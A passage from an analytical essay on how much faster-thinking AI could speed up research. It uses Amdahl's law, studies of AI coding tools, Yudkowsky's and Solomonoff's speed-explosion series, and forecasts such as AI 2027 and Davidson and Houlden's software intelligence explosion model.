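But the fast researcher can think for much longer before each experiment, because a subjective year of planning takes only 29 hours. If this cut the rounds from 20 to five, the project would take a little over five months, nearly eight times faster than at first. Testing several ideas at once might cut the five rounds to two, which would make the project 19 times faster. If the researcher also designed instruments that worked twice as fast, it would be 37 times faster.

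The numbers are invented, but they show why p isn't fixed. Amdahl's law holds at every stage, yet the limit on the project's speedup rises because the waiting time falls from 20 months to one. Most of the gain comes from using the extra thinking time to avoid experiments.

Each of these methods has limits. If two theories both fit all the existing data, planning can't remove the need for an experiment to decide between them. Faster instruments take time to build. Running experiments side by side requires many more tests when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a researcher tests ten options in each round and builds on the best. Three rounds in sequence take 30 tests. Doing all three at once means testing every combination, which takes 1,000. A machine like the one in *Think Twice* could run those in a single batch, but six rounds would take a million tests instead of 60.

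### Mathematics, AI research and drug trials

Mathematics involves less waiting than other fields, but still some. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 after about six years of work, much of it with a computer. The journal's referees took another four years to review it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. At s = 300, Hales could have done six years of thinking in about a week. If the referees had still worked at human speed, the proof and its review would have taken about four years instead of ten, a speedup of only 2.5.

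Hales later led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, which he had estimated would take 20 years of labour. A mind running 300 times faster than a human's could do that much work in 24 days. Adding the week for the original proof gives a total of about a month instead of ten years, which is roughly 115 times faster. This total leaves out computer time, but the longest part of the check took about 5,000 processor-hours, which a thousand processors could finish in about five hours. Mathematics can therefore get most of the benefit of a 300-fold speedup, provided that other people trust the checking program.

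AI research involves much more waiting because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours of chip time in 2024. Spread over 16,000 chips, that is roughly 80 days, and the chips would not have run any faster if the researchers had thought more quickly.

Researchers can save time by testing ideas on small models. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the computation, so the same chips could train it in 19 hours. But some results from small models don't hold for large ones, and a fast AI researcher would itself use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

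Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess was that their imaginary automated company would make progress 20 times faster with the same total computing power, so it would have to get 20 times as much progress from each hour of chip time. Better-chosen experiments and more efficient training methods might achieve this, but nobody has measured how much waste they could remove. More chips would also help, though they take a long time to make.

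Drug trials are where faster thinking would save the least time. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 340 days later. Designing it at s = 300 would have taken under ten minutes, saving only two days of the whole period. Faster minds could also have saved time in planning the trials, organising production and analysing the results.

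The main trial would have taken about three months even if all 30,000 participants had joined on the same day. They received two doses four weeks apart, and regulators wanted half of them to be followed for at least two months after the second dose. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. With the same dosing schedule, that would have required them to accept a shorter follow-up.

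For most drugs, Amodei blames much of the delay on weak effects, which are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only a ninth as many. Clinical development often takes six to ten years, but he thinks a very effective drug could get through it in about one. Most of that speedup would come from finding a better drug. A trial that has to measure survival after five years takes at least five years, however fast researchers think. They can sometimes use an early sign instead, such as a blood test result, but only after someone has shown that it predicts survival.

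### What happened when coding became faster

Data from software development show what happens when one stage of a job speeds up and the others don't. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from automatic completion to agents that work unattended.

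| Output | Increase with all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 180 per cent |
| Projects worked on | 50 per cent |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30 per cent |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra units of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones.

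A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. If code and human work count equally and both start at 1, then

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles while the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5, and under it output can at most double. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below one and the human work doesn't increase.

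The effect on users was smaller still. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users need more time to find them.

A company can also remove a bottleneck by changing the work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief had set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company accepts into its code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company was still accepting most of them. The researchers' main estimate of the gain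 associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46 times, after they allow for changes that affected everyone.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. As the company turned to automatic review, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but this measure would not reveal every defect, or code that will be hard to maintain.

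This supports the reply that p is not fixed, because the company kept its reviewers from delaying everything, though partly by having people check a smaller share of the changes. Automatic review doesn't always help developers keep up, either. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it had as much difficulty keeping up with reviews as those who did not.

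These studies counted output per month, not how fast a mind thinks. Output can rise because several agents work at once, even if each takes as long as before. The counts can also understate gains, since one release may contain many more improvements than the last. Even the basic speedup is hard to measure. METR (2026) called its newer experiment unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI, but it thinks the true speedup has probably grown.

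The developers' tools also did only part of the work. A fast mind of human quality could review changes, fix errors and prepare releases itself, so the ceiling that Demirer and colleagues found might not apply to it. The remaining delays would depend on whether people trusted it to work unchecked and how quickly users adopted what it made.

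## Fast minds that design faster hardware

A fast mind that designed computer chips could run on the chips it designed. Each new chip would speed up the mind, which would then finish designing the next one sooner. Chalmers calls this feedback loop a speed explosion. It is the most ambitious version of the speed argument, because a modest speedup would be enough to start the loop.

### A series that adds up to four years

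Chalmers quotes a short statement of the idea from Yudkowsky's 1996 article *Staring at the Singularity*. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that machines of human quality take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one, the next in six months, and so on:

total time = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

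The series has infinitely many terms but adds up to four years, so speed would become infinite at that point. Most of the growth happens at the end. After ten doublings, the machines run at s = 1,024 and about a day and a half remains. After twenty, s is just over a million and two minutes remain.

The machines themselves would not notice an explosion, because each doubling would take them two subjective years. Similarly, the inhabitants of Hutter's simulated world notice nothing when someone speeds it up.

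Chalmers credits the argument to an earlier article, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describes a different loop. Solomonoff, an AI researcher, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve twice as fast if there were twice as many computer scientists. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial computer scientists. If c is the size of this community, x the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending, his equations are

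growth of c per year = R × x

growth of ln x per year = 0.1733 × c.

Both c and x start at 1, and 0.1733 is the rate that halves costs in four years. The community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R = 1, after 11.1 years if R = 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R = 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Diminishing returns to extra researchers would delay this but not prevent it. If progress grew only with the square root of their number, the community would become infinite after about 18 years instead of 11 at R = 0.1.

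These equations don't require any researcher to think faster. Adding a second machine at the old speed counts as much as doubling the first machine's speed, so the model is about throughput rather than latency, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's model.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He also noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies replaced one another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

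### Speed without intelligence, and intelligence without speed

The better-known idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a more intelligent machine, which could design a still more intelligent one.

Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other. An emulated engineer might design ever faster chips without becoming any cleverer. A series of machines might each write a better mind for the next while all running at the same speed on the same hardware.

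He also considers what happens if the two occur together. Suppose every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and both quantities grow without limit, but speed grows much faster. After twenty generations, the machines are a million times faster and 6.7 times as intelligent, assuming a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful. At constant speed, twenty generations would take 40 years.

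Infinitely many generations do not guarantee unlimited intelligence, either. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, all the generations together would add only about 21 per cent.

### When part of the work stays slow

Yudkowsky's series holds only if every part of the two years' work speeds up. Thinking speeds up, but a new chip also has to be made in a factory, where a wafer of advanced chips typically spends three months or more. Building a new factory takes years.

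Suppose that each doubling needs 1.5 years of thinking and half a year of fabrication. Then

time for the next doubling = 1.5 years ÷ s + 0.5 years.

The first doubling takes 2 years, the next two take 1.25 and 0.875 years, and the time per doubling approaches half a year instead of zero, which is Amdahl's law again. Speed grows exponentially, by a factor of nearly four each year in the long run, but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

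| Doublings | Speedup s | No feedback | Everything speeds up | Half a year of fabrication each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4 years, less a day and a half | 8.0 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 years | 4 years, less two minutes | 13.0 years |

The feedback still cuts the time needed for a thousandfold speedup from twenty years to eight, but minds running at that speed would experience the next six months of manufacturing as five centuries.

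They might spend those centuries designing better factories. If they cut the fabrication time by 10 per cent with every generation, the waits would total five years and the thinking three, so the calculation would again reach infinity after eight years. It avoids infinity only if the wait has a minimum, which in practice it must, because depositing and etching the layers of a chip takes some time however well anyone plans it.

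The doublings could also become harder. If each needed twice as much thinking as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years, as if there were no feedback.

The end of clock scaling is a more basic problem for this version of the argument. A designer who moves to a new chip now gets more colleagues rather than thinking faster, so the loop resembles Solomonoff's more than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

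Physical limits would end the series in any case. By the earlier formula for distance and heat, a mind with present cooling could reach a speedup between 11,000 and 88,000. This would take 13 to 16 doublings, or 9.5 to 11 years with half a year of fabrication each time. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed but argues that it probably allows speeds far beyond ours. These estimates support his view, so the failure of the infinite series weakens the speed argument much less than it may seem to.

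### From chips to software

Recent forecasts focus on AI systems that improve AI software and hardly use this hardware loop. Software here means the algorithms, data and training methods that turn computing power into ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, explain that researchers can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to mass-produce. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that improving software avoids most physical bottlenecks, such as the time needed to build factories.

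Training delays software progress much as fabrication delays hardware progress, because a company must train each new AI model before it can help with research. But the company can shorten the training. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tested a variant of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. In this variant, some of each software improvement goes toward faster training instead of better AI models. Their main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

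### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Davidson and Houlden, who wrote their report for the research organisation Forethought, imagine that a company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This increases the amount of thinking 900-fold, but the computers available for experiments stay the same. In their simplest estimate,

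pace of software progress ∝ (speed × copies^0.6)^0.5.

The exponent 0.6 allows for duplicated effort among the copies, and 0.5 for the shortage of computing power. Thirty times the speed makes progress 5.5 times faster, and thirty times as many copies make it another 2.8 times faster, for a combined factor of 15. Extra speed helps more than extra copies. For the same 900-fold increase in thinking, 900 copies at human speed would make progress 7.7 times faster, while one copy at 900 times human speed would make it 30 times faster.

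After comparing this estimate with surveys and other methods, they chose a more cautious range of speedups, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They assume that software recently doubled in quality every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold speedup would shorten the first doubling to about 11 days.

Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on a quantity they call r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Their median value for r is 1.2, but r falls as software approaches its limits. With the median value for every parameter, the second doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the first, compared with 50 per cent in Yudkowsky's series. The pace peaks after about eight doublings, only 16 per cent above where it started.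 Nearly all of the acceleration in this case comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback.

One can test how much the 30-fold speed matters by changing it, adjusting the initial jump by the square root of the change, and running their formula for a year with the other values at their medians.

| Speed of each AI researcher | Initial speedup of software progress | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of recent AI progress |
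|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 30 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 25 | 33 | 4.1 |

The last column follows Davidson and Houlden in attributing half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power. Increasing researchers' speed from human level to 30 times that quadruples the first year's progress. A further tenfold increase raises it by only a quarter, because software progress slows as it nears its limits. The exact speed of a very fast researcher therefore matters much less than those limits, which Davidson and Houlden guess are between a millionfold and a ten-million-billionfold improvement in training efficiency.

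Their own simulations, which vary all these parameters, give about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Thinking speed grows little in this forecast. In one example, a millionfold increase in effective computing power turns 30,000 AI researchers at s = 30 into 30 million far more capable ones at s = 120. Speed doubles twice, while the number of researchers doubles about ten times. In Chalmers's terms, this is mainly an intelligence explosion, with large population growth.

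The most questionable assumption is that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, at a declining rate but without a ceiling. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated a value of 0.25 for ordinary software development, which may not apply to AI research. But with that value and equal weights on thinking and experiments, a forecast of 15 times faster progress would fall to at most 1.26 times, even with the AI systems thinking just as fast.

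### The speed figures in AI 2027

AI 2027 also uses the number 30, but with a different meaning. Its "superhuman coder" completes programming tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human engineers. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) specify that this speed refers to the time taken to complete tasks, so the system doesn't necessarily think or write at 30 times human speed. They estimated from METR's data that the AI systems of the time were about five times faster than people on average, and they allow several extra months for AI systems to become fast and cheap enough to meet the definition of a superhuman coder.

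Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate what would happen if every researcher at an AI company worked 30 times faster. Each would have only a thirtieth of the computing power per subjective hour. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because leading AI companies depend more on large experiments, and then estimated 22 per cent for a thirtieth:

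30 × 0.22 = 6.6, or about 7 times faster progress.

If they had kept the poll's 60 per cent and extended it at the same rate, they would have got 14. Their adjustment for a poll of six people therefore halves the estimated value of a 30-fold speedup.

They also account for having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best, and for the lack of variety among copies. They estimate that a "superhuman AI researcher" would make progress about 25 times faster, a "superintelligent AI researcher" 250 times faster, and a general superintelligence 2,000 times faster. The estimates for the researcher milestones all assume the same 30-fold speed and the same number of copies, so the rise from 25 to 250 comes entirely from better thinking.

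*AI 2027* needs these multipliers to reach superintelligence in about a year. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario, adds up the median estimates of how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence with the same computers and no help from AI. These are 4, 19 and 95 years, or 118 in total. A constant 250-fold speedup would cut the total to less than six months, but a 25-fold speedup would still leave almost five years.

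The forecasters have since become more cautious. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), their December update, no longer requires a superhuman AI researcher to be 30 times faster or more numerous, only to match the productivity of a project's best researchers. It also gives the ratio between the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes and the time the previous doubling took, which is easy to compare with Yudkowsky's series.

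| Source | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (1996) | 0.5 times as long | 2.0 years |
| AI 2027 | about 0.7 times as long | 3.2 years |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.2 times as long | 26 years |

The new median includes only improvements in research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. More computing power and better programming would make progress faster than the last row suggests. The forecasters are also very uncertain. In 38 per cent of their simulations, successive doublings still get faster, and in 17 per cent, progress is at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

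The update omits two things that bear directly on the speed argument. It does not model AI systems that design or manufacture better chips, although Lifland thinks this could make a substantial difference within a year. Kokotajlo also writes that he wants to think more about serial bottlenecks, because the model assumes that computing power for experiments will be in short supply. A company with plenty of chips might still have to wait for one experiment to finish before it can design the next.

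### Feedback in AI research so far

The historical evidence on r doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down, because the estimate depends on judgements about how to adjust the data. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Further adjustments raise it to 4, then reduce it to 1.2, mainly to allow for fixed hardware and for improvements that get harder to find. Without the first adjustment, the others would give a value well below 1, which means that progress slows down.

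It is also difficult to measure how much AI already helps. In early 2025 Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. *AI Futures Model* mentions an Anthropic survey in which researchers reported that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but also a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI helped them. The update made its median forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later, and about two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help along the way.

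In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but were getting stronger.

The forecasts concern AI systems that have taken over all of the research, so these findings do not refute them. Even with such systems, Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate is that software progress would only double in pace. But leading models already write several times faster than *AI 2027*'s figure for human thought, and up to 56 times faster on special hardware. If AI research mainly lacked speed, its pace should already have changed more than it has. People still choose much of the work and check the results, and experiments still run only as fast as the chips allow.
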